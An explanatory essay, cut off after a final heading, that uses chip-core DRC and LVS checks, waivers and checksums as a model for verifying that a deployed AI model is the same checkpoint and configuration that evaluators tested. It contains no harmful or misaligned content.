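# Chip-core DRC and LVS checks as a model for verifying that a deployed AI model is the one that was evaluated

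## What a chip-core check and an AI evaluation each certify

Companies that design computer chips buy much of their circuitry from other companies. The seller often delivers a block of circuitry as a hard core, which is a finished layout. The layout is a file of geometric shapes that a factory uses to make the masks for printing the chip. The seller also provides reports from two automatic checks. A design rule check (DRC) tests whether the shapes follow the factory's manufacturing rules. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) tests whether the circuit formed by the shapes matches the one the designer meant to build. Engineers call a core clean when neither check reports any errors except those the parties have formally agreed to accept.

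AI developers also publish reports, which give a model's scores on evaluations run before its release. Evaluations are sets of tasks and questions that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The public then uses a model of the same name over the internet, and outsiders mostly have to take the provider's word that it is the model that was evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to check. A certificate like the one that comes with a chip core might close that gap, or it might depend on features of chips that AI models lack. The idea is a conjecture to test against cases, and AI evaluators have no established practice based on it.

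### The designer, the foundry and the integrator

A reusable block of a chip design is called an IP core (IP for intellectual property). *Hard IP offers some hard-core values* (Strolenberg, 2000) distinguishes hard IP, which is mask layout, from soft IP, which is code. The buyer of a soft core still has to turn the code into a layout, while the buyer of a hard core receives a layout drawn for one manufacturing process and has to redraw it to fit the rules of any other. A DRC result therefore applies to one layout and one set of rules, and is no longer valid if either changes.

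Three companies are usually involved in such a core. The designer draws the layout and sells it. The foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs and writes the rules for each of its processes in a rule deck, a versioned file that checking software can read. The integrator buys cores, adds its own circuitry, and assembles them into the chip that the foundry will make. In *Shifting left with Calibre solutions*, an article for Siemens, which sells the checking software, Meeks says that most cores come from specialist design firms and that foundries usually certify hard cores for a given process.

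The Taiwanese foundry TSMC runs a large scheme of this sort, described on its *IP Alliance* page. Designers submit reports and data on each core, TSMC assesses and scores them, and integrators look up the scores on a website. The scheme covered more than 60,000 cores in August 2023. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, quotes a TSMC manager who called the posted results, for lack of a better term, a "Consumer Report for IP". According to the trade site SemiWiki, the scheme starts with a "physical review" consisting of DRC, LVS and two further electrical checks, and tests on manufactured samples come later.

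An integrator who has the layout and the rule deck can rerun the checks. Synopsys, which sells both cores and design software, treats full DRC and LVS runs on incoming cores as a minimum in its *Guidelines for Successful IP Integration and Tapeout* (2013). But *For SoC, It's the Whole* (Gee, 2004) reports that many design teams assume bought cores are clean or don't have time to find out. Gee worked for a firm that sold automation for this job and so had some reason to emphasize the neglect. The workload can be large, though. Gee describes one customer's chip with 303 blocks from five vendors.

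Sometimes the integrator cannot rerun the checks because the core's designers keep its layout private. Designers who protect a core with a non-disclosure agreement may hand over only its pin positions, a timing file and an empty stub. For these cases, ChipFlow's *macrostrip* tool makes a hollow frame with the right pins. The integrator's contractor builds the chip around the frame, and the holder of the real layout inserts it at the end. The tool matches the frame to the core by name. Anyone who builds a chip this way has to trust that the inside of the core is correct and that whoever inserts the layout picks the right version of the file.

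TSMC states that it does not guarantee that a core will work in any given design, even if the core has already worked in silicon. Gee warns more specifically that blocks that pass DRC and LVS on their own can produce DRC and LVS errors once they are in the full chip. The certificate therefore covers only the core, and the full chip still needs its own checks.

### The checkpoint and the system around it

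AI evaluation has a similar split between a part and its surroundings. The part is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. The weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a language model's behaviour comes from them. One training run produces many checkpoints, and developers test more than one. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card (the long report that accompanies a release), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final one, and a "helpful-only" one, which lacks the usual training to refuse. A customer would expect to reach only the final checkpoint.

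A checkpoint produces output only when software loads it and feeds it text. The served system is everything that helps produce the answer a user receives. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in this system the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's words), document retrieval and other tools, filters against misuse, sampling settings, serving software, hardware, and the routing that sends each request to a machine. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's public name.

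Such changes can alter test results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt on its claude.ai website made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than the same model did through the programming interface with no system prompt. Numerical format can also matter. To save money, a host may quantize a model, which means storing or computing its weights with fewer bits, and this slightly alters it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve one underlying model "with materially different capabilities" and tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the settings. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks for much the same in *What information should AI evaluators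 share?*, saying that readers need these details to see how a result relates to their own use.

A complete evaluation result gives the score of one checkpoint, run with particular settings and a particular prompt, on a particular test. A public model name is much less specific. Some names are snapshots, which the provider intends to keep fixed to one version, and others are aliases, which the provider may point at newer versions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' personas drift over long coding sessions, reports that the hosting company Together AI used the name DeepSeek-V3 for a service running the V3-0324 weights, released in March 2025. A customer who relied on that name and looked up the original DeepSeek-V3's scores would have read about a different checkpoint.

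### Hashes and signatures

A hash identifies a file more reliably than its name does. It is a short string that software computes from the file's contents, and in practice changing even one bit of the file gives a different string. Two people with copies of an enormous checkpoint can check whether the copies are identical by comparing their 64-character hashes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that software security already uses hashes this way. An audit of a device's firmware cites the hash of the file that the auditors examined, and a later reader can compare it with the hash of another copy.

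To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A developer can sign a dangerous checkpoint as easily as a safe one, so the signature is not evidence of quality. A signature on a stored file also doesn't show which file a server has loaded.

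### Four comparisons

Checks on chips and AI models differ considerably in what they compare, and much confusion comes from treating a pass in one comparison as a pass in another.

DRC compares a chip layout with rules that apply to every layout for that manufacturing process. A similar AI evaluation is an auditor's test of a checkpoint against a content-safety standard on a fixed benchmark. Many layouts can satisfy one rule deck and many models can satisfy one standard, so a pass does not identify what passed. DRC software examines the shapes in the layout file, whereas evaluators have to run the model and sample its answers, so their result also depends on the configuration they use.

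The chip parallel looks weakest for LVS, which compares a chip's layout with its specification, the intended netlist, which lists the circuit's devices and the connections between them. AI has only a limited equivalent. Software that loads a checkpoint can compare the names and dimensions of its weight arrays with those the model's architecture calls for, and stop if any are missing or the wrong size. Every checkpoint from the same training run would normally pass, including half-trained ones. No document lists what the weights should be, because training finds them. Developers do describe how a model should behave, but these descriptions are prose, and nobody can yet derive a full account of behaviour from the weights to compare with them.

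Comparing one artifact with another is simpler. For chips, an XOR comparison does this by overlaying two layouts and reporting every area where their shapes differ. Synopsys recommends it for confirming that the core in the finished chip file is the version the designer supplied, and explains why LVS cannot confirm this. A read-only memory (ROM) holds its program in the layout itself. If an engineer uses the wrong ROM layout, the same mistaken reference is likely to select the wrong ROM schematic too. LVS then passes because the two match, even though the chip contains the wrong program.

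A hash can serve the same purpose for AI models, though it shows only that two files differ, not where. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator who records the hash during a test can request the same version later. However, the evaluator gets the hash through Replicate's own interface and still relies on Replicate to run the version requested.

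The remaining comparison is between the artifact and the chip or system produced from it. A chip can come back from the factory with faults even if its layout is clean. TSMC's later assessments address this with measurements from test chips, including some from split lots, which are wafers that a foundry deliberately processes towards the edges of its tolerances. For AI, the equivalent is to examine the server while it answers users. One method is attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation and in which hardware in the provider's machine signs a statement of the software and data the machine has loaded.

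Without that cooperation, an outsider can only compare answers, and answers can vary even when nobody has changed the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the way the server grouped requests into batches could change the text, even with the temperature, which controls random word choice, set to zero. It recommends first deciding whether the requirement is identical text or stable performance on a task, and testing for identical text only where a product or an audit requires it.

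### The question a conformity check answers

Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that "this system has property P" into two assertions: that evaluators tested a configuration and it showed P, and that later use under the same name reaches that configuration. A chip-style conformity check concerns the second assertion. Occasions of use can differ by date, region or customer account, and the evaluators' result carries over to a set of occasions when the name reaches the tested configuration on every one of them. The choice of occasions matters because a name may keep reaching the same configuration only for a week, or only for customers in one country.

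Read literally, the equation would fail whenever the provider moved some traffic to different hardware, because hardware is part of the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting only "materially different" configurations as a failure. A certificate would then need someone to decide in advance which differences are material, most naturally by listing the authorized configurations, in which a provider may serve a checkpoint and still claim that it is the evaluated model. Verification would mean checking whether the system answering a given user is the evaluated checkpoint in one of those configurations.

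Confirming that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated does not show that the model is good or that the evaluation was careful. A model that did badly on a safety test still passes the check if the provider keeps serving it. LVS has the same limit. Synopsys notes that LVS cannot distinguish an effective scheme for connecting a chip to electrical ground from an ineffective one, since the layout may match the schematic either way.

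## How a chip core is checked against foundry rules and its schematic

DRC compares a layout with a rule deck, and LVS compares it with the intended netlist. Engineers write both files beforehand, and a clean result is only as reliable as the file used for the check. Engineers can specify manufacturing requirements much more fully than they can specify what a circuit must do.

### From process limits to a rule deck

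A foundry's equipment has physical limits. If two wires lie too close together they may merge on the silicon, and if a wire is too thin it may break. *Fundamentals of Layout Design for Electronic Circuits* (Lienig and Scheible, 2020) describes two steps that turn such limits into something software can check. The limits first become written rules, such as a minimum distance between two wires. Each rule then becomes code for a particular checking program. Both steps simplify the limits, and where a rule can't express a limit exactly, it includes a small safety margin. As a result, the design rule check (DRC) sometimes reports errors in a layout that the factory could make without trouble. An engineer who knows the process well may waive such a false error.

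Most rules concern the width of shapes, the spacing between them, and how far a shape on one layer must extend past or surround a shape on another. Some rules prevent damage during manufacturing. The factory builds a chip layer by layer, and partway through, a long piece of metal may be connected to a transistor's gate but not yet to anything that would drain its charge. The metal then collects electric charge, like an antenna, and the charge can destroy the thin insulation under the gate. DRC software checks only shapes, so foundries usually express this rule as a maximum ratio of metal area to gate area.

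The American foundry SkyWater has published the rules for its 130-nanometre process in SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*. (A PDK, or process design kit, is the package of files a foundry gives designers.) Each rule has a number, a description, usually a value, and sometimes flags. One flag marks rules that DRC does not check and that designers should treat as guidelines. Another marks rules that are compulsory for a core but only recommended for a full chip, such as the ban on floating wires, which connect to nothing. A core may still contain a floating wire if the surrounding chip will connect it, and the owners of the core and the chip are responsible for agreeing on what it will connect to.

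Foundries also have to check that the deck itself works. Michael White, then a marketing director at the software company Mentor Graphics, explains how in Electronic Design's *What Does Design Rule Signoff Really Mean* (2011). A foundry starts with the deck from its previous process, because most of the old rules still apply. Its engineers draw test layouts, run the rules on them, study the errors, and revise the layouts and rules until the people in charge of the process accept the results. They may also make and analyse real silicon. The foundry keeps a regression suite, a set of tests with known correct results, to confirm that the deck still behaves as expected after later changes. For example, the deck for GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process, described in FOSS EDA Tools' *DRC Documentation*, comes with a folder of tests.

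The foundry does this work with one company's checking program. The deck running on that program defines what the foundry will accept, and other programs must reproduce its results before the foundry certifies them. White's company sold such a program, which is a reason to be wary of the article's advice that firms use a single tool throughout. The article also acknowledges that test layouts never include everything customers will draw, so foundries keep changing the rules and the code for as long as a process is in use.

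### Measuring one gap

SkyWater's rule m3.2 requires shapes on the chip's third metal layer to be at least 0.3 micrometres apart. Two parallel wires drawn 0.28 micrometres apart on this layer would violate the rule.

The code repository FOSS EDA Tools (2020) contains an open-source deck, based on SkyWater's written rules, for the free program KLayout. A typical line specifies a layer, a type of measurement, a distance, and the message to print if the program finds an error. KLayout reads the layout file, in which every shape has a layer number, and picks out the shapes on the layer it needs. It then looks for edges closer together than the minimum distance. The two wires are 0.02 micrometres too close, so the program records their location and the number of the rule they break.

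SkyWater requires designers to place most shapes on a grid with steps of 0.005 micrometres, so the gap is exactly 56 steps wide and should be at least 60. The designer can fix the error by moving one wire four steps away from the other. Trimming a wire would also work, as long as it stays at least 0.3 micrometres wide, the minimum width on this layer. The required gap can depend on the shapes on either side of it. SkyWater requires 0.4 micrometres next to very wide metal, so a gap of 0.35 would pass between two ordinary wires but fail there. Spacing rules also cover notches, which are gaps between two parts of the same shape.

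Corners are harder because there is more than one reasonable way to measure between them. Suppose two shapes sit diagonally from each other, with their nearest corners 0.25 micrometres apart both horizontally and vertically. The straight-line distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.354 micrometres, so the shapes pass. A "square" measurement uses the larger of the two offsets, 0.25, so they fail. A "projection" measurement considers only edges that face each other, and these shapes have none. According to Silvaco's *Measurement of Spacing Checks in Guardian DRC*, toolmakers added other measurements because straight-line distance did not always reflect the tolerances factories needed as chip features shrank. Whoever codes a rule therefore has to choose the right measurement. One of SkyWater's polysilicon rules applies only to parallel edges, so the open-source deck uses projection for it.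 Most of the deck's other spacing checks use straight-line distance.

Some rules apply to areas instead of gaps. SkyWater's method checks the density of the pattern on a metal layer within a square window 700 micrometres wide, which moves across the chip in steps of 70 micrometres. At the border of a core, the window also covers part of whatever the integrator has placed next to it, so a core that is clean by itself can produce errors in the full chip.

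Coding rules by hand can also introduce mistakes and omissions. Comments in the open-source deck mark several rules as not coded. One line checks for a distance of 0.235 micrometres, as SkyWater's rule requires, but its error message gives the minimum as 0.18. The deck also skips all its checks on the transistor layers unless the user switches them on, so someone who ran it unchanged could get an error-free report for a chip with badly drawn transistors.

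### What a perfect DRC result assures

Lienig and Scheible say that because foundries write their rules conservatively, manufacturability is "typically one hundred percent assured with a perfect DRC result". Their textbook gives no failure rates to support this judgement. Siemens, however, describes shapes that pass the basic rules but still print badly. Foundries responded by supplying libraries of known bad patterns for DRC software to search for. Lienig and Scheible's claim is therefore most convincing for a mature process, where the foundry has already seen many designs fail and has added rules to catch the causes.

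Functional requirements are different because, according to Lienig and Scheible, design software can model them only in part and so cannot check them completely. Engineers mostly test function by simulation, feeding inputs to a model of the circuit and looking at the outputs. Even a small circuit can have too many possible inputs to try them all. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ input patterns, and a simulator running 100 million of them per second would need 5,849 years. Intel simulated its Pentium processor extensively and still sold it with a fault that gave wrong answers to some divisions, which cost the company $475 million.

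A foundry can use the same rules for every customer and improve them after each failure, whereas every new circuit has its own purpose and needs its own tests. An evaluator who samples an AI model's answers is much like an engineer who simulates a circuit. The result covers only the inputs that the evaluator tried and leaves many others untested.

### From shapes to a netlist

A layout can pass DRC and still contain the wrong circuit, which LVS is meant to catch. According to the website Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, a designer can forget a contact, swap two connections or place a transistor twice without breaking any manufacturing rule.

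The layout file contains only polygons, so LVS software must first work out what circuit they form. It uses an extraction file, written for the particular process, that specifies which layers connect to each other, which combinations of shapes make a device, and which of a device's dimensions determine its electrical properties.

Extraction starts with the devices, and the software records a transistor wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses a region of diffusion, which is silicon treated to conduct. The strip is the transistor's gate, which controls whether current can flow between the diffusion on one side (the source) and the diffusion on the other (the drain). The software identifies the transistor as n-type or p-type from how the silicon is treated. It also measures the transistor's length and width, which affect how much current the transistor can carry.

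Next the software finds the nets, which are sets of electrically connected conducting shapes. Two shapes on the same layer belong to the same net if they touch, and a contact can join shapes on different layers. The software merges shapes this way until it has found every connection. It then produces the extracted netlist, which lists each device and the nets its terminals touch.

LVS software derives the layout's netlist from the shapes themselves. Because designers build most circuits from standard cells, the software could instead read each cell's name in the layout and look up its contents in a library. Lienig and Scheible explain that an error in the library would then appear in both netlists, so they would match and the comparison would miss it.

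### A NAND gate with one wrong connection

A NAND gate is a small circuit with two inputs, A and B, whose output Y is 0 only when both inputs are 1. It has four transistors. Two p-type transistors sit side by side between the power supply and the output, one with its gate connected to A and the other to B. Two n-type transistors sit one after the other between the output and ground. In this example, the upper one has its gate connected to B and the lower one to A. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate is at 1, and a p-type transistor conducts when its gate is at 0. The circuit has six nets: A, B, Y, the supply, ground, and the short wire between the two n-type transistors. (Real transistors have a fourth terminal, connected to the silicon body, which this example leaves out.)

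To compare the layout's netlist with the schematic's, LVS software has to work out which nets in the two correspond. Many wires in a layout have no name, so the software can't match them by name alone. KLayout's *LVS Compare* explains that the program mostly ignores names and relies on how things connect.

*Sub Gemini*, by Ohlrich, Ebeling and colleagues, describes how the netlist-comparison program Gemini works. Gemini represents each netlist as a graph in which every device and every net is a point, and a line joins a device to a net wherever one of the device's terminals connects to that net. Gemini then gives each point a starting label, which depends on the type of device or, for a net, is the number of connections.

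Suppose the layout designer mistakenly connects the lower n-type transistor's gate to B instead of A. The table gives the number of connections to each net in the schematic, in this faulty layout, and in a layout where the designer instead swaps the positions of the two n-type transistors.

| Net | Schematic | Gate wrongly connected to B | n-type transistors exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
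| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ground | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wire between n-type transistors | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The faulty layout still has four transistors and six nets, so counting them would not reveal the error. But A now has one connection and B has three. The layout therefore has two nets with three connections, while the schematic has only one, so no pairing of the nets can make the graphs match, and LVS fails. In use, the error also lets current run straight through the gate from the supply to ground when A is 0 and B is 1, because a p-type transistor connects the output to the supply while both n-type transistors connect it to ground.

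When the layout is correct, the starting labels agree, but they do not identify every net because four nets have the label 2. Gemini therefore relabels the points repeatedly, using their neighbours' labels. For each of a point's connections, it multiplies the neighbour's label by a number for the type of terminal, then adds the results to the point's old label. Source and drain share one number because swapping them does not change how a transistor works.

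In an example with made-up numbers, n-type transistors start with the label 5 and p-type transistors with 7. A gate connection has a weight of 2, and a source or drain connection has a weight of 3. The supply net connects to the source or drain of two p-type transistors, so its new label is 2 + 3×7 + 3×7 = 44. The wire between the n-type transistors gets 2 + 3×5 + 3×5 = 32, Y gets 60 and ground gets 16. A and B each connect to one gate of each type, so both get 2 + 2×7 + 2×5 = 26, and Gemini still can't distinguish them.

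Gemini next relabels the transistors in the same way. Both p-type transistors get 371. The upper n-type transistor touches the output and gets 333, while the lower one touches ground and gets 201. When Gemini relabels the nets again, A becomes 26 + 2×371 + 2×201 = 1,170, and B becomes 26 + 2×371 + 2×333 = 1,434. Every net now has its own label. One more step would separate the p-type transistors, since one has its gate on A and the other on B. If the layout is correct, the same calculation gives the same labels for it, and the software can pair every point without using names.

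Two different points could get the same number by chance, but Ohlrich and colleagues say this method gives the same result as exact labels with very high probability. In general, comparing two graphs can take impractically long, but circuits are easier because most points soon get a unique label. Where a circuit is highly symmetrical, as in the branching wires that distribute a clock signal, relabelling may leave several equally good candidates. KLayout then picks one and goes back to try another if that choice leads to a contradiction.

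### The same gate with its transistors exchanged

The last column of the table shows what happens if the two n-type transistors change places, so that the one controlled by A is next to the output and the one controlled by B is next to ground. Current can still reach ground only when both conduct, so the gate's logic is the same. Each net also has the same number of connections. But for this layout, Gemini's calculation assigns 1,434 to A and 1,170 to B. Software that ignores names would match the schematic's A with the layout's B and find no fault.

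Silvaco's *Parallel/Series Merge and Reduction of Devices* demonstrates this with the same circuit. The company's LVS program first reports that the two versions' netlists are "topologically EQUIVALENT" but that the labels do not match. After the user turns on the parallel reduction and series reduction options, the program reports that the netlists are equivalent. Series reduction replaces the two n-type transistors with one combined element whose inputs may appear in either order, so both versions of the gate reduce to the same netlist.

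The option matters more when the gate is part of a larger circuit. A and B then come from different places, so the software can't match A with B without causing a contradiction elsewhere. LVS will report an error unless someone has marked the inputs as interchangeable.

Designers need other reductions for routine layout choices. A layout designer may split one wide transistor in the schematic into two narrower ones side by side. In Silvaco's example, the schematic has one n-type transistor 1.6 micrometres wide, and the layout has two that are each 0.8 micrometres wide. The program reports that the netlists are not equivalent until the user allows it to merge parallel transistors. A similar option merges two transistors in series that share a gate signal, so two that are 0.4 micrometres long count as one that is 0.8 long. KLayout's *LVS Netlist Tweaks* covers a harder case, in which two split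 transistors in series need an extra connection in the extracted netlist before the program can recognize the halves as parallel.

LVS therefore compares two netlists after applying a list of permitted changes, which the user can help define. According to Open Circuit Design, users of Netgen, another free comparison program, write a command file declaring which device types count as the same and which terminals may be swapped. KLayout treats a NAND gate's inputs as interchangeable only if the user declares them so. According to its documentation, the inputs have the same function but differ physically.

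Permissions can also hide mistakes. *Integrated Circuit Engineering 2*, McNally's (2003) course notes from the University of Southampton, describes an option that accepts series transistors in a different order. Turning it on stops the program from checking transistor sizes, so McNally tells students to use it sparingly and to correct the order when they find a difference. KLayout lets users set a tolerance for a device's measurements, skip a measurement, or ignore a whole class of devices. To help track down an error, users can also declare two nets the same, but KLayout warns them to remove this instruction before the final check because it "may mask real errors".

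Swapping the n-type transistors would change a hash of the layout file, and an XOR comparison would show a difference wherever the shapes had moved. Neither method can show that the logic is the same. LVS can accept the swap because machine-readable rules specify which differences do not matter. A list of authorized configurations would do much the same for an AI model.

### What a clean report has to name

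Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, part of a chip-design course, runs DRC and LVS checks on an encryption circuit with more than 135,000 cells, laid out for SkyWater's process. The DRC report, as printed in the course, consists of the circuit's name, an error count of zero, and a note on how the program counts errors. The LVS report ends with "Circuits match uniquely", meaning that every net and device had only one possible match. Both checks passed even though timing analysis had found three violations of electrical limits.

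An integrator who received only those lines would not know what had passed or what it had been checked against. A clean report therefore has to identify the layout file, the reference netlist, the versions of the rule deck and checking tool, and the options the engineer chose. It should also list any waivers.

The layout file comes first because DRC and LVS must check the same one. mflowgen's *Layout-vs-Schematic (LVS)*, documentation for a tool that automates chip-design steps, warns that running the checks on different layouts breaks the link between them. One file might pass DRC and another LVS, but nobody would know whether either file was both manufacturable and consistent with the schematic. A project can easily produce several layout files. In the Silicon Sprint course, for example, two programs each write one, and an XOR comparison confirms that they match. The report can identify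 the layout and the reference netlist by their hashes.

Different versions of a rule deck can give different results for the same core. SkyWater's rule dnwell.3 requires at least 6.3 micrometres between deep n-wells, which isolate parts of a circuit. The 2020 version of the open-source deck in FOSS EDA Tools checks this rule, but another version there has the check commented out. A core with two deep n-wells 5 micrometres apart would fail with the first version and could pass with the second. Both reports could accurately name the SkyWater deck without identifying which version the engineer used.

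The choice of checking program can affect the results because each company's program needs its own code for the same rules. In Electronic Design, White describes long discussions between foundries, core suppliers and customers over whether a difference in results is a real violation or a harmless disagreement between programs. The Silicon Sprint course runs DRC with two free programs, KLayout and Magic, because each covers a different subset of the rules.

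The options set for a run can change what DRC and LVS check. GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process comes in variants with three, four or five metal layers, and FOSS EDA Tools instructs users to select one before running DRC. Other options turn off groups of rules. For LVS, *Usage*, the instructions for the chip process of the German research institute IHP, includes options to combine devices and to leave the netlist unsimplified. A report can show zero errors even if the run used the wrong variant or had groups of rules turned off.

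The final line of an LVS report can also oversimplify the result. In laygo2's *example lvs*, a tutorial for a layout tool, Netgen reports that two netlists match uniquely, then lists several mismatched measurements. The tutorial explains that these mismatches are harmless because one program writes a transistor's length as "l" and the other as "L", and the two programs describe split transistors differently. An integrator would need the full report to see this, because a transistor of the wrong size might produce a similar message.

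### The reference netlist

LVS cannot tell whether the schematic is right. Oklahoma State University's *Netgen* describes the program as comparing a layout with a netlist "that is assumed to be correct", and Illinois Institute of Technology's *LVS (layout vs. Schematic) using Gemini* uses the same words about Gemini. If a designer needs a NOR gate but draws a NAND gate in the schematic, LVS will pass a layout of the NAND gate and fail a layout of the NOR gate the designer needed.

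For large digital circuits, the reference is usually a netlist that software generates from code describing what the circuit should do, rather than a schematic that somebody drew. The netlist may change during layout. In the Silicon Sprint course, students add buffers to strengthen some weak signals after software has placed and wired the circuit. The buffers appear in both the layout and the reference netlist, so LVS passes. This shows that the layout matches the latest netlist, but not that the netlist still does what the original code described.

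Engineers use a different method for that, called equivalence checking, which proves mathematically whether two descriptions of a circuit behave the same way. The course's list of steps includes an equivalence check after LVS. According to mflowgen, LVS should compare the layout with the same netlist that engineers simulate in their tests, since otherwise the test results apply to a different circuit from the one the foundry will make.

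Even when all these comparisons succeed, the original code may describe the wrong circuit. Lienig and Scheible distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers have designed the circuit correctly, from validation, which checks whether they have designed the correct circuit. DRC and LVS belong to verification. For validation, Lienig and Scheible rely on customers testing the finished product in practical use.

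## Waivers and checksums when a core is reused or changed

A core can work in chips that have sold for years and still break some of the foundry's rules. *Automating Design Rule Waivers in SoC IP Reuse*, by Koranne and Adke of Mentor Graphics, says that bought cores routinely come with waivers, which are agreements that particular violations may stand. (An SoC, or system on chip, is a large chip assembled from many cores.) The paper describes a way to carry waivers from the core's designer to the integrator, and to cancel them if anyone changes the core. A certificate for an AI model would need a similar rule for when an approval ends.

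### Why working cores contain violations

In Electronic Design's *Automated Waiver Management*, John Ferguson, also of Mentor, gives several reasons to waive a violation. Some violations are false errors, which even a well-written rule can produce. Others are real but would spoil so few chips that fixing them would waste time. In rare cases, a company knows that a violation will noticeably cut the number of working chips but accepts the loss because the chip is profitable and demand is high.

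Other violations arise because the designer drew the core for different rules, which may be an earlier version of the foundry's rules or those of a slightly different process (Hossam, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013, *Improving SoC productivity through automatic design rule waiver processing for legacy IP*). White, in *Getting Your Design to Market Without “Waivering”*, writes that foundries compete for customers, so a foundry will sometimes accept a core that doesn't quite fit its rules. A waiver may therefore mean that the violation is harmless, or only that someone has agreed to accept its consequences.

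The core's designer negotiates each waiver with the foundry, which makes the final decision. GlobalFoundries' *2.0 Scope*, part of the manual for its 180-nanometre process, requires the foundry's approval for any departure from the rules. If a design has violations, the designer must formally request a waiver before the foundry will accept it for manufacture. The foundry has an interest in granting waivers because it wants the business, but it is a separate company from the one that drew the layout. An AI developer that tests its own model and decides which failures to accept has no separate company approving those decisions.

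When an integrator puts the core in a larger chip, DRC measures every shape again and reports the waived violations again. White says that they look just like new ones. The integrator may spend time tracing a violation to the core, then more time asking the supplier to confirm that the foundry has already waived it.

Hossam and colleagues criticize two ways engineers used to deal with this. Some edited the rule deck to ignore errors that touched a marked area, but this could also hide real errors. Others ran the normal deck and then deleted any error that exactly matched an entry on a list, but the match failed whenever the surrounding chip slightly changed the error's shape.

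### Storing waivers in the layout file

In Koranne and Adke's system, the core's designer runs DRC and marks the errors that the foundry has agreed to waive. DRC reports each error as a shape covering the problem area. The software copies the marked shapes into the core's layout file, on a layer that the foundry reserves for waivers. A naming convention links each shape to its rule. According to Hossam and colleagues, TSMC has reserved such layers in its 28-nanometre process, partly to prevent other tools from writing on them by accident.

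The integrator later runs DRC on the whole chip with the foundry's ordinary deck, and the software compares each error with the stored shapes. An exact match would be too strict, so the foundry sets how closely the two must agree for each rule. Suppose two wires run side by side for 2 micrometres up to the core's edge, 0.28 micrometres apart where the rule requires 0.3, and the foundry waives the error. The integrator then continues both wires outside the core at the same spacing for another 0.2 micrometres. The error is now 2.2 micrometres long, and the waiver covers 2/2.2, or 91 percent, of it. With a minimum of 90 percent, the software would still waive the error. If the wires continued for a full micrometre instead, the waiver would cover only 67 percent, and the error would stay on the list.

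A second criterion is how much of the waiver's shape the error overlaps. Another applies when one error touches several waivers, and the software can either refuse to waive it or add the waivers' areas together. Koranne and Adke let both the foundry and the integrator set matching margins. An integrator who sets wide margins could therefore waive more than the foundry intended, so a reader of the final report needs to know the margins.

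The software reports real errors, waived errors and unused waivers separately. A waiver may go unused because someone has fixed the error, because the error has changed shape too much in its new surroundings, or because the waiver no longer fits a newer version of the rule. The integrator has to check each unused waiver to find out why.

This method collects waivers from a finished core, but some cores don't exist until the integrator generates them. Chip designers usually create memory blocks with a program that assembles standard pieces into whatever size they need. These blocks break ordinary rules by design, but waiving every error inside them could hide real mistakes. Electronic Design describes software that instead stores permitted arrangements, such as two memory cells side by side, and checks each generated block against them.

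### Binding waivers to the core's contents

A checksum is like a hash, though some kinds are easy to forge. Koranne and Adke attach one to the waiver shapes, and the software checks it before applying any waiver. This catches accidental changes to the waivers or the core.

The checksum also lets the software identify a core by its contents instead of its name. Suppose a supplier delivers a core called ABC with its waivers in a separate file, and the integrator renames the core XYZ. Koranne and Adke's software searches the chip for a block whose checksum matches ABC's, finds XYZ and applies the waivers to it. A chip can contain thousands of blocks, so the software saves time by computing checksums only for blocks that contain the same number of smaller cells as ABC.

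If the integrator keeps the core's name but slightly alters the core, the checksum no longer matches and the software ignores all of the core's waivers. Every waived violation that is still there returns to the error list. This rule is strict, since an edit in one corner cancels a waiver in the opposite corner that it could hardly have affected. But ignoring a waiver only takes up someone's time, whereas wrongly applying one could ruin a set of masks. An AI evaluator could similarly tie each accepted failure to the hash of one checkpoint, so that any further training would cancel the acceptance. The strictness would make more sense for AI models than for chips, because an engineer can often see that a layout edit doesn't affect a distant gap, while further training can change a model's behaviour in places nobody was trying to change.

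An ordinary file hash is too strict a check for layouts. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018), in *Layout Database File Control*, point out that opening a layout in a design tool and saving it again changes the hash, because the file includes its creation date. The same geometry can also be written in many ways. A file lists a polygon's corners starting from any corner and going in either direction, so there are eight ways to list the corners of a square. Converting a checkpoint to another file format likewise changes its hash, even if every weight stays the same.

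Their solution is to convert the shapes to one standard description and hash that, a method on which their company, XYALIS, holds a patent. They also divide the layout into windows and compute a separate hash for each layer of each window. This helps with a common kind of repair, in which engineers change only a few layers of wiring so that the factory can reuse partly processed wafers. Comparing the hashes shows whether the lower layers are identical and which windows of the wiring have changed, without retrieving the original layout.

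Software, as well as people, can change a core. Khalaf's *Securing your silicon*, a December 2025 article for Siemens, says that the programs that add wiring and filler metal to a chip sometimes insert or delete shapes inside cores. Most of these changes break no design rule, so DRC doesn't report them. The article promotes a Siemens tool that compares every copy of a core in the finished chip with the supplier's original, and it gives no figures for how often such changes happen. Synopsys offers a similar check that uses a database of checksums from approved layouts, so both companies evidently expect some customers to find altered cores in their finished chips.

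### How much work the system saved

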